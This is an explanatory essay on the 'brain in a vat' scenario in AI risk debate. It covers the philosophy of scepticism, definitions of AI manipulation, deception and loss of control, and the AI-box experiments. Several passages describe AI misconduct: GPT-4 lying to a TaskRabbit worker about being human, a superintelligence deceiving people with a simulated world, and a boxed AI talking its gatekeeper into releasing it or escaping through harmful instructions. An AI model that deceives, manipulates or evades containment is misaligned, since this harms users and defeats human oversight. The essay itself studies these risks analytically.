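# The "brain in a jar" scenario in AI risk discussion

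## What "brain in a jar" means in talk of AI risk

The brain in a jar is a thought experiment about a mind whose experiences all come from a machine instead of from the world they seem to show. Philosophers usually say "brain in a vat", and *Theory of Cognitive Relativity* (2018), a paper on machine intelligence, treats the two names as equivalent. People who discuss the risks of artificial intelligence use the image for several quite different situations.

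In the usual telling, a surgeon removes a living brain from its body and floats it in a tank of fluid that keeps it alive. Wires connect its nerve endings to a very powerful computer. The computer sends in the electrical impulses that eyes, ears and skin would otherwise have sent, and it also reads the impulses that come back out. It must do both, because the person would notice a mere recording as soon as they tried to turn their head. When the brain sends the signal for lifting a cup, the computer calculates how the cup would have looked and felt as it rose, and sends the matching impulses. It seems to the person that they go on eating, working and talking to friends. On the ordinary reading, most of what they now believe about their surroundings is false. Philosophers call this kind of story a sceptical hypothesis, meaning one in which your experiences are just as they are now but most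 of your beliefs are wrong.

*Theory of Cognitive Relativity* questions whether a brain without a body would have normal experiences at all, because it would lack its connections to the body. The usual answer is to have the computer also supply the signals the body used to send.

The idea is much older than computers. In his *Meditations* of 1641, René Descartes imagined a demon who deceives him about the whole world around him and even about his own reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Brains in a Vat* treats the vat as a newer version of that story. The laboratory version seems to start with the philosopher Gilbert Harman, who suggested in 1973 that you might be the brain of an accident victim, the only part that survived, and that your keepers might be playing you a tape of the twentieth century to amuse you.

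In *Where Am I?* (1978), Daniel Dennett turned Harman's idea into a comic story. The Pentagon sends Dennett's body to recover a warhead under Tulsa while his brain stays in a tank in Houston, connected to the body by radio. The brain is literally in a vat, but nobody deceives it, and until the radios fail it sees what its own eyes see. The problem in the standard story therefore comes from whatever feeds the brain its inputs, not from the tank itself.

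Hilary Putnam gave the scenario its best-known form in 1981. He began with an evil scientist and then removed him, as Wright (1992) points out in *On Putnam's Proof That We Are Not Brains-in-a-Vat*. In Putnam's final version, every human being, perhaps every sentient being, is a brain in a vat, and automatic machinery gives them all one shared hallucination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism and Content Externalism* specifies that in this version the situation arose at random, the brains have always been in the vats, and no wicked neuroscientist or rebel machine is behind it. Putnam wanted this version for an argument, based on how words get their meaning, that we are not such brains.

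*The Matrix* (1999) brought back the villain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* summarises the film's premise as the whole human race in vats, living in a virtual reality fed to them by malignant artificial intelligence. In the film, humans created the machines. Many people who use the image when discussing AI are probably thinking of this film more than of Putnam.

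### What a full vat stipulates

The strongest version of the story assumes a great deal, starting with the machine's control of every input. The machine supplies the street outside, along with the newspaper, the friend's second opinion and any instrument the person might use to check on the street. Someone deceived by an ordinary liar can ask somebody else, because the liar controls only his own words.

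The person also has no way to tell from the inside. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, give this idea an exact form. They describe an agent's situation by what they call an interface. For every sequence of actions $a_0,\dots,a_t$ that the agent might take, the interface gives the probability of each sequence of outcomes $y_0,\dots,y_t$ that it would then observe:

$$p(y_0,\dots,y_t \mid a_0,\dots,a_t), \qquad t = 0, 1, 2, \dots$$

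Actions that the agent has not yet taken cannot change outcomes it has already seen. Behind the interface is a world model, a hidden process with its own states that turns actions into outcomes. Many different hidden processes, such as an ordinary world and a perfect vat, can generate the same interface. An agent that sees only its actions and their outcomes cannot tell these processes apart, however intelligent it is, because any experiment it runs has the same chance of each result under all of them.

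This condition is strong because the probabilities have to match for everything the agent might do. If a simulation gets one of them wrong, there is a difference the agent could detect. The result also covers only evidence that comes through the interface, so someone could still suspect a vat on other grounds, such as a belief that vats are common.

A brain in a full vat also has no way out. It can affect the outside only through the computer, and Putnam's brains have no earlier life to compare with the present one. *The Matrix* breaks these last two rules, since its plot depends on people finding out and leaving.

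The remaining feature is a controller with a purpose. The controller is whoever or whatever chooses the inputs that the mind receives. Putnam did not need a purposeful one because his question was about knowledge and meaning, and a cosmic accident raises that question as well as a villain does. The worry about AI is harder to state without one, because saying that an AI system will keep people ignorant implies that it aims at something, or at least that its training has shaped it to act as if it did. Evidence about what AI systems aim at therefore bears directly on the AI worry but does not affect Putnam's scenario.

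Ordinary situations often have some of these four features without the others. A pilot in a flight simulator gets nearly everything she sees and hears from a computer, but she knows this and can leave. A prisoner whose guards choose his newspapers cannot leave, but he knows he is in prison. A comparison between an AI system and a brain in a jar may hold for one feature and fail for the other three.

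### Who is in the jar

The phrase has no settled meaning in discussions of AI risk, and no standard text defines it. Writers disagree about who is in the jar.

Most of the AI systems in this discussion are language models. A language model is a program that has learned statistical patterns from an enormous amount of text and writes its reply a small piece at a time, choosing each piece based on the text so far. An AI agent is a language model with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, which it uses to work through a task in many steps. These tools let an agent send an email or delete a file, while a plain chatbot can only put words on a screen.

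The use closest to Descartes puts a person in the vat and makes an AI the controller. In *Illusory world skepticism*, Susan Schneider (2024) imagines Pandora, a superintelligent AI, meaning one that outdoes humans at every mental task. Pandora builds a simulated world to deceive its inhabitants, with false laws of physics, a fake history and an invented religion. Schneider does not think this particular story is true, but she argues that we should take something like it seriously. She starts from the simulation argument, which holds that if advanced civilisations survive and choose to run simulations of worlds like ours, we are more likely than not inside one. She adds that the oldest civilisations would be millions or billions of years ahead of us and that the most advanced of them have probably turned into AI, so the builder of such a simulation would probably be an AI, and that AI systems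 can deceive. She concludes that the chance of living in a deliberately false world is not negligible, though it may not reach ten percent.

Part of Schneider's evidence for the step about deception comes from observation. In a safety test of GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, the system needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. It hired a worker through TaskRabbit, and when the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to be a human with poor eyesight. The AI produced a false belief to get a result, but it told one lie to one worker, who could have declined the job or asked somebody else. That is very far from creating a counterfeit universe. Schneider uses observations of AI to make an old sceptical story more credible, and she does not use that story to show that AI is dangerous.

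Other writers put the AI in the jar. Rosas and colleagues do this with human testers as the controllers. Developers would like to test an AI agent in a simulated world before releasing it into the real one, but accurate simulations take a lot of computing power. To test a simple robot, they don't need to simulate the quantum physics of the whole planet, or regions the robot can never reach. They only need to reproduce the robot's interface with the world, and they can choose among all the hidden processes that generate it. Rosas and colleagues show that no single choice is best for every purpose, because the most compact simulations are harder to interpret. This version reverses the usual moral roles, since the deceiver is a safety engineer and the jar protects the people outside it.

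*Brain in a Vat* (2023) also puts the AI in the jar, but for an unrelated reason. It argues that the language models of the time were no more than brains in a vat, because they learned from patterns in text and had no contact with the things the text was about. The concern is that a model's words may not be about the world in the way a person's are, not that someone is deceiving the model. It is unclear how far this still holds, since an agent that runs a program and reads the error message gets a response from something other than text written beforehand. A related scenario is the boxed AI, a system whose only connection to the outside is a narrow channel, usually text, to a human who decides whether to let it out.

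In another version, the future goes wrong and humanity as a whole ends up in vats. The clearest statement of this idea is a film, *The Matrix*. Schneider calls the film's notion of using human bodies as a power source far-fetched. The film also makes the machines hostile, which the general idea does not require. Harman's keepers played their tape to amuse the brain, and a future AI might likewise keep people in a pleasant illusion out of something like kindness. Robert Nozick's experience machine, a device that gives its user any experience they like, raises the question of whether that would be bad for them.

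The similar phrase "brain in a box in a basement" refers to a different scenario. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, used it in June 2025 to describe a learning algorithm running on a computer. He thinks that the human cortex runs on a fairly simple learning method, that a small group could discover something like it, and that superintelligence could then arrive suddenly with few people watching. He guesses that a human-level system of this kind might need only about one gaming graphics card. The dispute about this scenario concerns how fast AI will improve and who will reach superintelligence first, and nobody in it lives in a false world.

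### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and loss of control

Persuasion is the broadest term writers use for an AI's influence on people. It means changing what someone believes or does through any kind of communication, including honest argument. If a friend gets you to take the train by showing you the timetable and the fares, they have persuaded you without doing anything wrong.

Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of informing it. A salesman who calls on a widow the week after the funeral because he knows she will sign anything is manipulating her, even if every word he says is true. Deception means causing a false belief in order to bring about some result, as when a car dealer winds back the mileage counter. The buyer may reason well from the false reading and still overpay. Manipulation and deception overlap, and an effective swindle generally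 uses both.

The vat is a much better picture of deception than of manipulation. Nobody has tampered with the brain's judgement in the standard story. It draws sensible conclusions from bad material. A chatbot that flatters a lonely user into a poor decision is doing something else, and it could do so without telling the user anything false about the world. (Descartes's demon, who could interfere with reasoning itself, covers more ground than the computer does.)

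Policy writers define these terms differently. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, defines manipulation as identifying and exploiting vulnerable users or contexts, and deception as systematically producing false beliefs through misrepresentation or by leaving out key information. This definition of deception does not mention an aim, so a system could arguably meet it by regularly misleading people with nothing to gain. A count of "deceptive" behaviour under this definition may therefore be higher than under one that requires a purpose.

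Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, redirect or stop an AI system. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues use the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's distinction between active and passive loss of control. In active loss of control, the AI system undermines human control, on purpose or otherwise. A lorry whose brakes fail on a hill is a rough analogy. In passive loss of control, people stop exercising meaningful oversight, roughly as when a firm lets software set its prices for so many years that none of its staff could do it by hand. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect loss of control to come gradually, unlike the vat scenario, in which a person is either in the vat or out of it.

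A United States Senate bill from September 2025 defines loss of control far more loosely. According to a summary by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, its "loss-of-control scenario" includes an AI system behaving contrary to human instruction or operating beyond its intended scope. A system could do either while its operators could still switch it off. Under the stricter definition, that would be a fault, and possibly a warning, but not yet a loss of control.

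Deception is one possible route to loss of control, since people cannot correct what they do not know about. But people can also lose control without being deceived, as with the lorry. The car dealer deceives a buyer without taking control of anybody, so evidence that an AI system can mislead its users is not yet evidence that they could not stop it.

The European Union's AI Act gives one legal definition of manipulation. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits selling, deploying or using an AI system that employs "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the technique has the objective or effect of "materially distorting the behaviour" of a person or group by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". It must also lead them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way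 that causes or is reasonably likely to cause someone significant harm. Article 5(1)(b) separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities that come from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.

The article allows honest persuasion and a good deal of manipulation. For example, a chatbot may play on a user's feelings if it doesn't cause significant harm. The technique has to be "purposefully" manipulative or deceptive, unless it is subliminal, but the resulting distortion of behaviour need not be intended. The Act comes close to the brain-in-a-jar scenario in Recital 29, part of its explanatory preamble, which mentions virtual reality and interfaces between machines and brains because they allow more control over the stimuli a person receives.

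## The philosophical argument and what it can prove

Philosophers use the brain in a vat mainly to argue that people know much less about the world than they think. The argument has three lines, in which P stands for something you would ordinarily claim to know, such as that you have hands.

1. I can know that P only if I also know that I am not a brain in a vat.
2. But I do not know that I am not one.
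3. So I do not know that P.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who thinks they know they have hands must reject a premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Content Externalism and Skepticism* finds the same form of argument in Descartes, with dreaming in place of the vat. It also suggests why the vat replaced older scenarios. Dreams are arguably less vivid and coherent than waking life, and nobody can explain the evil demon's powers, whereas a computer attached to a brain at least sounds like engineering.

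The first premise relies on a principle that philosophers call closure. If you know one thing, and you know that it implies another, then you know the other thing too. With $K$ for "I know that",

$$\big(K(P) \wedge K(P \rightarrow Q)\big) \rightarrow K(Q).$$

Someone who knows that a parcel is in Leeds, and knows that a parcel in Leeds is not in York, knows that it is not in York. Having hands implies not being a bodiless brain, so closure leads from knowledge of your hands to knowledge that you are not in a vat. (A belief such as "it is sunny" needs slightly more work, because it might happen to be sunny outside the laboratory. The brain would then be right by luck, which is not knowledge.)

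The argument for the second premise is that a perfect vat would give you exactly the experiences you have now. Looking at your hands cannot rule out that you are a brain in a vat, because that brain would have the same visual experience.

G. E. Moore argued in the other direction. He held up his hands, claimed to know that they were there, and concluded that an external world exists. Many philosophers find this proof unsatisfying. Crispin Wright's explanation is that Moore's grounds for trusting his eyes already depended on there being an external world, so they could not give him a new reason to believe in one. A driver makes a similar mistake if he reads half a tank off the fuel gauge, infers that the tank is half full, and concludes that the gauge is accurate. Closure may still hold, since Moore may know both that he has hands and that there is an external world, but he did not learn that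 the world exists by looking at his hands.

Other replies question how much the sceptic demands. According to Rinner (2016), in *Brains in Vats and Semantic Externalism*, the sceptic treats fallible knowledge as a contradiction in terms, so a single open possibility of error rules out knowledge. David Lewis proposed a less demanding rule, under which you know something if it holds in every possibility your evidence leaves open, except those you are properly ignoring. Under this rule, a woman buying gloves knows that she has hands, but she may not know it in a philosophy seminar that evening, where she can no longer properly ignore the possibility that she is a brain in a vat.

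### Putnam's reply and Brueckner's repair

Putnam argues that you can know you are not a brain in a vat, at least in the version where the brain has been in its vat for its whole life. His argument is based on what words refer to.

Putnam starts from semantic externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on the speaker's causal contact with the world. He imagined a man called Oscar, who lives on Earth, and Oscar's double on a planet where the rivers contain a liquid that looks like water but has a different chemical structure. Both men say "water", and nothing inside their heads differs. Putnam judges that Oscar's word refers to water and his double's word refers to the other liquid, and that this was already so in 1750, before anybody knew the chemistry. In another story, a picture of a tree falls from a passing spaceship and is found by people who have never seen or imagined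 a tree. Neither the picture nor a mental image that matched it exactly would represent a tree to them.

Putnam then applies this to the brain.

1. Nobody can refer to vats without some causal contact with vats, or with things in terms of which they could describe vats.
2. A brain that has always been in a vat has had no such contact.
3. So its word "vat" does not refer to vats. If it refers to anything, it refers to something like the part of the computer program that produces the brain's experiences of vats.
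4. So when this brain thinks "I am a brain in a vat", the thought is true only if it is a simulated brain in a simulated vat.
5. It is a real brain in a real vat, and in its simulated life it is a person walking about. The thought is false.

The brain does have one connection with a vat, which keeps it alive. But the vat would do this whatever word the brain used, so the connection gives no reason to think that "vat", rather than some other word, refers to the vat.

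If you are not a brain in a vat, "I am a brain in a vat" is simply false when you say it. So the sentence is false whoever says it, a little like "I do not exist".

Anthony Brueckner noticed a gap in this reasoning in 1986. Putnam's steps show that your sentence "I am a brain in a vat" is false. To conclude that you are not a brain in a vat, you also need to know that the sentence means what it appears to mean. If you might be in a vat, you might be speaking the vat's version of English, in which the sentence is about simulated vats. So you seem to need to know where you are before you can use the proof.

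Brueckner's repair was to adopt a shorter argument, which other philosophers had proposed in 1984.

1. If I am a lifelong brain in a vat, my word "tree" does not refer to trees.
2. My word "tree" refers to trees.
3. Therefore I am not a lifelong brain in a vat.

It seems safe to claim that your word "tree" refers to trees even if you don't know which language you speak, because you use the same language to talk about trees and about the word. Rinner accepts that this removes the circularity, and thinks the same defence would have saved Putnam's original version. But he discusses a different problem, which Brueckner himself had pointed out. The repaired argument works only if the bits of program behind the brain's tree experiences are not themselves trees. People learned from experience that trees are not bits of program, so someone answering a sceptic about experience cannot assume it. Brueckner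 developed another version to avoid this problem, but Rinner argues that it fails too.

One defence is to give up the aim of a proof that doesn't rely on experience. Putnam never claimed to have such a proof. He later complained that the sceptic's talk of computers, brains and electrical impulses is "simply stolen from our world picture". This seems a fair response to anyone who uses brain science to cast doubt on all science, but it won't persuade a sceptic who is willing to leave out the details of the tank.

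Thomas Nagel, among others, was not persuaded by Putnam's argument. He accepted for the sake of argument that a brain in a vat cannot have the true thought that it is in a vat, but replied that the sceptic should instead say, "Perhaps I cannot even think the truth of what I am". Putnam's defenders answer that a consistent externalist cannot give any content to the idea of a truth we are unable to think. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is far from clear what Putnam's argument proves, and that still seems right after forty years of attempts to repair it.

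### Entering the vat as an adult

Even a flawless version of Putnam's reply would cover only brains that have spent their whole lives in vats. *The Matrix as Metaphysics* (Chalmers, 2003) gives a case it misses. Suppose somebody secretly connected Chalmers yesterday to a simulation in which he flies to Las Vegas and gambles in a casino. He now believes he is in Las Vegas. He learned that name in the ordinary world, so it still refers to the ordinary city, and his belief is false because he is actually in a laboratory in Tucson.

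Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. Rinner thinks the recent case has less sceptical force than the lifelong one, because someone newly put in a vat still has true beliefs about things such as where he was born. David Christensen thinks the two cases are equally troubling. Several others, including Putnam in 1998, dismiss the recent case because medicine cannot yet do anything like it. That is a sensible argument, but it would fail if the technology arrived.

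Someone who starts relying on an AI system at the age of thirty is in the same position as the gambler with respect to language. If a chatbot tells her that her brother has been stealing from her, the word "brother" refers to her actual brother, so semantic externalism does not protect her from forming a false belief about him if he has stolen nothing. Unlike the lifelong brain, though, she has thirty years of mostly true earlier beliefs, some of which may conflict with what the chatbot tells her.

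This advantage might not last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy claims only that a newcomer's words would keep their old meanings "at least for a while", so their meanings could later change. After enough years in the vat, the gambler's "Las Vegas" might refer to the simulated city, which would make his belief that he was there true. Few people would think this rescued him, since his captors would still decide what happened to him. This suggests that false belief is only part of what is wrong with putting someone in a vat.

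### Whether a simulated world is a deception

Chalmers thinks that lifelong residents of a simulation are right about nearly everything. He accepts that he cannot rule out having always lived in one, but he rejects the premise that knowing you have hands requires knowing that you are not in a vat. He thinks "I have hands" would be true in the vat as well.

Chalmers reaches this view by breaking the simulation story into three claims. The first is that physical processes rest on a deeper level of computation. The second is that beings outside physical space and time created the physical world. The third is that minds also lie outside physical space and time, and exchange signals with bodies inside it. Some physicists take the first claim seriously, many religious believers accept a version of the second, and Descartes held something like the third. None of them had to conclude that there are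 no chairs. Chalmers argues that a lifelong simulation combines these three claims and adds only that the creators designed the computation as a simulation. If chairs would still exist under each claim separately, they should still exist under the combination, and they would consist of bits.

One objection is that a simulated storm makes nobody wet. Chalmers answers that a computation detailed enough to track every particle has enough causal structure to underlie real physics, regardless of who built it or why, provided it connects to people's experiences in the right way. The storm on a forecaster's computer lacks that connection, but one that soaked the simulated coat of someone who had always lived in the simulation would count as a storm for that person.

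He allows some exceptions. If the simulation started last week, its inhabitants have false beliefs about the past. They may also be wrong about how much control they have over events, if the creators interfere.

Schneider accepts that simulated worlds are real in Chalmers's sense, but argues that he conflates two meanings of "real". A world can exist, with solid objects in it, and still be an orchestrated deception. She judges whether a world is deceptive by what its builder intended. Physicists who simulate particle collisions and climate modellers both simplify a great deal, but they aim for accuracy, while the builder of an illusory world sets out to distort on a large scale. She calls an AI that did this "the technophilosopher's ultimate evil demon". Part of her story about a deceptive AI named Pandora sounds more like today's internet. Pandora stocks her world with lesser AIs and gives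 them an internet to play in, where they plant disinformation, manipulate how users react, harvest the resulting data and begin again.

Chalmers (2024) replies to her and two other critics in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*. He points out that an AI can intend to deceive people and fail. If the machines in *The Matrix* believe they have tricked everyone into thinking there are tables, they have made a philosophical mistake, because there are tables. He makes a similar point about Pandora's false laws of physics. The inhabitants of her world don't know the outer world's laws, but their beliefs are about their own world, where the laws she wrote hold.

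He then distinguishes global misinformation, which would deceive people about the whole world, from local misinformation, which deceives them about many particular facts. He doesn't have a clear picture of how simulators could manage the global kind. The local kind is easy to picture because it would work the way misinformation does now.

Chalmers seems to have the stronger argument about tables and physics, because Schneider's test depends on the builder's aim, which alone does not make anyone's belief false. Her example of a fake history is stronger. If Pandora switched her world on last Tuesday and filled its libraries with accounts of wars that nobody fought, her inhabitants would be wrong about those wars, and Chalmers's own exception for recent simulations implies this. Their views end up fairly close, since both think that an AI could deceive people about many particular things, and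 the worry about AI systems depends only on that possibility.

Chalmers sets aside the possibility that simulators could directly alter people's memories or reasoning, as Descartes's demon does when it makes him doubt that two plus three is five. He thinks this kind of scepticism is particularly hard to defeat but has little to do with simulation, since someone could tamper with minds in an ordinary world. Even a manipulative chatbot has far less power than the demon, because it can affect someone's reasoning only through what they read or hear.

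Other philosophers deny that a completely isolated mind has any beliefs to be wrong about. John McDowell holds that thoughts get their content from a creature's more or less successful dealings with its surroundings. Robert Brandom holds that they get it from a social practice of giving and asking for reasons. A mind that has been alone with a demon since its creation has neither, so on these views it can't be mistaken about anything.

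That answers the sceptic, but it has a grim consequence for some AI enthusiasts' hope that a future AI will give everyone a private simulated world arranged to suit them. If nothing in that world ever resisted its occupant, and everybody in it agreed with whatever he said, he might eventually stop having thoughts about anything. McDowell allows that a brain which once had a body could be different, because memory might connect it tenuously to the world, so the danger would be greater for people born inside the simulation. Anyone who agrees with Chalmers that a simulated house is a real thing to think about can reject this conclusion, but then loses this answer to the sceptic.

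### From possible to probable

Suppose the sceptic is right, and nobody can rule out the vat. That still leaves open how likely the vat is. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows why. Let $V$ be the hypothesis that you are in a vat and $E$ be everything you have ever experienced. Then

$$\frac{P(V \mid E)}{P(\neg V \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid V)}{P(E \mid \neg V)} \times \frac{P(V)}{P(\neg V)}.$$

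The left side is the odds that you are in a vat after taking your experience into account. The last fraction is the odds before doing so, and the middle fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence favours the vat. In a perfect vat, your experience is exactly as likely as it is outside, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds do not change. A starting probability of one in a million stays at one in a million, and one in ten stays at one in ten. If your experience were a hundred times more likely in a vat, one in a million would rise to about one in ten thousand, but the sceptical argument depends on your experience being equally likely in both cases.

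The likelihood ratio is 1 only if the story stipulates a vat that matches your life. Someone who suspects only that they are in some kind of vat has to consider everything its controller might have shown them, including dragons, so an ordinary life may be unlikely even if the vat could produce it. If only one such vat in a thousand would produce a life as ordinary as yours, the likelihood ratio is one in a thousand, and your prior probability of one in a million falls to about one in a billion.

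The starting probability has to come from somewhere else, and people who offer one rely on claims about technology and motives. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, reports that Chalmers gives scenarios of this sort a probability of about 25 percent, but he does not take them seriously himself. He asks why anyone would build so many complete simulations of lives like ours. A research project could usually use something much smaller, and doing it for recreation would be rather sadistic. Simulations that keep living bodies would take too many resources to run in large numbers, and he doubts that pure software can have experiences at all. The argument is supposed to show, from our own picture of the world, that most minds like ours live in simulations. He thinks it loses much of its force whenever someone has to explain a missing step with "who knows why they'd do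 it?"

Chalmers replies that simulators could have the same reasons people have for running simulations today, such as science and prediction. He also shows how little he needs from Godfrey-Smith. Suppose you give only a 10 percent chance that conscious, humanlike simulated beings are possible, and only a 10 percent chance that anyone would create them in large numbers. If the two are independent, the chance of both is

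$$0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01,$$

and he thinks that one percent is plenty to take seriously. One can dispute both inputs, and that is the right sort of thing to dispute. Neither of them comes from the observation that a perfect vat would look like home.

These figures and Schneider's estimate are about whether people already live in a simulation. They don't give the probability that an AI system will deceive or control its users, and deriving that probability from them would require a further argument. The possibility of perfect deception was just as open in 1641, before AI systems existed.

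An estimate of the risk from AI has to start with whether a system can get people to believe false things or act against their own judgement, whether its training has left it with a tendency to do so, and whether it has the opportunity. Opportunity depends on how much of a person's information passes through the system and on whether anyone else is watching. Multiplying the probabilities of ability, tendency and opportunity, as Chalmers multiplied two probabilities, would probably give too low an answer, because the three are unlikely to be independent. For example, a system that is good at persuading people may also be able to persuade them to give it more access.

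### Total and partial deception

A total deceiver controls everything its victim could use to check for deception. If the deceiver controls only some of it, the likelihood ratio between being deceived and not being deceived need not be 1, so the victim's checks may provide evidence about which is true.

Suppose a man asks a chatbot for the safe dose of a medicine and thinks there is a 1 percent chance that it is misleading him. He then checks the printed leaflet in the box. Assume the leaflet would differ from an honest chatbot's answer 2 percent of the time, because of a misprint or a slip, and from a misleading chatbot's answer 98 percent of the time. If the two differ, the likelihood ratio is 98 divided by 2, or 49. The odds that the chatbot is misleading him rise from 1:99 to 49:99, a probability of about 33 percent. If he then phones an equally reliable pharmacist who has not seen the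 leaflet and who also disagrees with the chatbot, the probability rises to about 96 percent. These percentages are invented, but the arithmetic would work in much the same way with others. No number of phone calls would help a brain in a vat, because the computer would also generate the pharmacist's answers.

Total deception is also very hard to keep up for anyone with a normal life. Eric Schwitzgebel, another of Chalmers's critics, suggested that a simulation might contain a single city, with a false screen at the edge and fake news from everywhere else. Travellers would vanish at the boundary and reappear with false memories of their trips. Chalmers asks where those memories would come from. If he remembers a long video call with Schwitzgebel in California, something had to produce Schwitzgebel's half of the conversation, and a crude imitation would have been easy to spot. The person on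 the screen will mention friends, and some of those friends will phone people in New York. The simulators would soon need to simulate most of the Earth, and the inhabitants would then be right that the rest of the world exists. The simulators could save effort by tampering with people's minds to hide the gaps, but no chatbot has that power over its victim.

Partial deception is much easier, since a lie about a medicine only has to hold up until somebody reads the leaflet, and many people never do. A second source helps only if it is independent. If the man photographs the leaflet and asks the same chatbot to read it to him, a chatbot that is misleading him can repeat the wrong dose. He will then hear that the leaflet agrees whether or not the chatbot is honest, so the likelihood ratio is back to about 1 and he has learned almost nothing from checking.

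## Thought experiments about an AI that can only talk

An AI that can only display text can't affect the outside world unless a person acts on what it writes, and people can refuse. This was once a popular reason for thinking that even a very intelligent AI would be harmless if nobody connected it to anything else. It was also a reason to propose boxing, a safety measure that confines the AI to conversation and lets the person who talks to it, known as the gatekeeper, decide whether to release it.

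A boxed AI is a little like a brain in a vat, since the gatekeeper can choose everything it receives. The gatekeeper can leave the room and ask somebody else, so the AI chooses only a small part of what she receives. She seems to have a large advantage, and people who worry about AI have tried in several ways to show how she could lose it.

### Advice and the person who acts on it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, they agree that people could make an AI harmless by burying its computers under a dozen metres of concrete and never going near them. The AI would then be "safe, but useless", because nobody could get a cure for cancer out of it.

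The AI is useful only if somebody acts on what it writes. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine that it is allowed to talk to only one person, Alice, and that its developers hope to get miraculous new technology through her. Alice would have to carry out many steps that she doesn't fully understand, because nobody would need the AI for technology that people could already work out. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that Alice gives the AI arms and legs.

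Yudkowsky and Soares think a clever enough AI could probably talk even the most suspicious gatekeeper into anything. People often take this to be their argument, but they say their argument doesn't depend on it, and they seem to be right. Suppose Alice asks the AI for a new antibiotic and gets back forty steps for making one. She follows them because that is her job. If the fortieth step produces a poison, she has done the harm even though nobody talked her into anything.

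The argument requires the AI to produce something harmful, by design or by mistake, and Alice's checks to miss it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare checking a superintelligence's invention to examining a machine built by an alien race with a strong incentive to trick you. Their version therefore relies on superhuman engineering instead of superhuman persuasion. Smaller harms require neither. A patient could be hurt if a chatbot gives the wrong dose of a common drug and a tired nurse relies on the answer without looking it up.

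A gatekeeper who accepted only answers that are easy to check would still get some use out of the AI at very little risk. For example, finding the two prime factors of 8,051 by hand takes a while, but anyone can check the answer, 83 × 97, in a minute. A gatekeeper could also allow only multiple-choice answers. Ten questions with four options each let through one of $4^{10}$ possible messages, or about a million, far too few to smuggle out the plans for a machine. But a single wrong "yes" can do a lot of damage if the question is whether a bridge will hold. The risk depends on what people do with an answer and how well they can check it, so limiting the number of words doesn't remove it.

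Yudkowsky and Soares now find the debate rather quaint. AI companies let their systems run code, use the internet and read people's email because that makes the systems more profitable. Yudkowsky and Soares add that if one company kept its AI tightly shut in, a more reckless competitor's AI would control the future. So the claim that an AI can only talk is false for AI agents. It is still roughly true of a plain chatbot. The point about Alice applies to such a chatbot, whose effects are as large as whatever its users do on its advice.

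### The AI-box games

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that an AI much smarter than any human could talk a determined gatekeeper into releasing it, even though the gatekeeper can always say no. In 2002 he offered to test this by playing the AI himself. His gatekeepers were Nathan Russell in March and David McFadzean in July, and each private text chat lasted at least two hours. He agreed to pay Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 if they did not let him out.

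He wrote a full set of rules only after the second game, though he says he followed the AI player's rules in both. The AI player can tell any lie and make any promise within the story, but may not offer the other player anything real, such as money. A release counts only if the gatekeeper makes it knowingly and voluntarily, so the AI player can't win by tricking him into typing the words. The gatekeeper must keep talking until the time is up, and he may not consult his friends. Otherwise he can resist however he likes, including by dropping out of character or refusing to be convinced for no reason.

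Some of these rules make winning harder for the AI player than escaping might be for a real AI. The AI player doesn't win if the gatekeeper accepts a blueprint that a real AI could use to get loose, so the game leaves out Alice's situation. It also leaves out the night janitor with a mobile phone, whom a real AI might find easier to persuade.

Other rules help the AI player. He decides the result of every test the gatekeeper runs, so if he claims to have supplied a cure for cancer, the cure works. If the gatekeeper inspects the AI's source code, the AI player describes what the gatekeeper finds. Yudkowsky justifies this by arguing that a sufficiently advanced AI could rewrite its own code and disguise its thoughts. But these rules give the AI player much of the power of a vat's controller, and unlike the man with the medicine leaflet, the gatekeeper can't ask an independent source.

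Russell and McFadzean both let him out. Yudkowsky later played three more games, for stakes of thousands of dollars, and won the first and lost the other two. That makes three escapes in five games. Justin Corwin, another early player, ran 26 games with no time limit against people he had approached himself, and got out in many of them but not all. (In the later piece with Soares, Yudkowsky recalls a game in which the other player put up $20 and he put up nothing. In both games of 2002 he was the one who stood to pay, so he must mean a different game or have misremembered the terms.)

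Other people have since played the game. Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, calls winning "ridiculously easy", but he played the gatekeeper in the first of the two games he reports, so only the second could have been an escape. He also came to think that Yudkowsky's rules were lacking and wrote changes to them, which makes his results harder to combine with other players' results. A later player describes losing as the gatekeeper in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*.

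Almost nobody outside the games knows how the winners got the gatekeeper to let them out. Yudkowsky's rules allow players to reveal only the outcome unless both agree to share more, and he has never published his own transcripts. People usually suggest familiar, everyday methods, such as befriending the gatekeeper, offering him something he badly wants, threatening him within the story or wearing him down.

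According to *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment*, an essay that treats Tolkien's Ring as a hostile AI, the AI player seems to win about half the time. That figure is an impression, and the games could not support a more precise estimate. Even if Yudkowsky's five games had been a perfect random sample, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for his true success rate would be roughly 15 to 95 percent.

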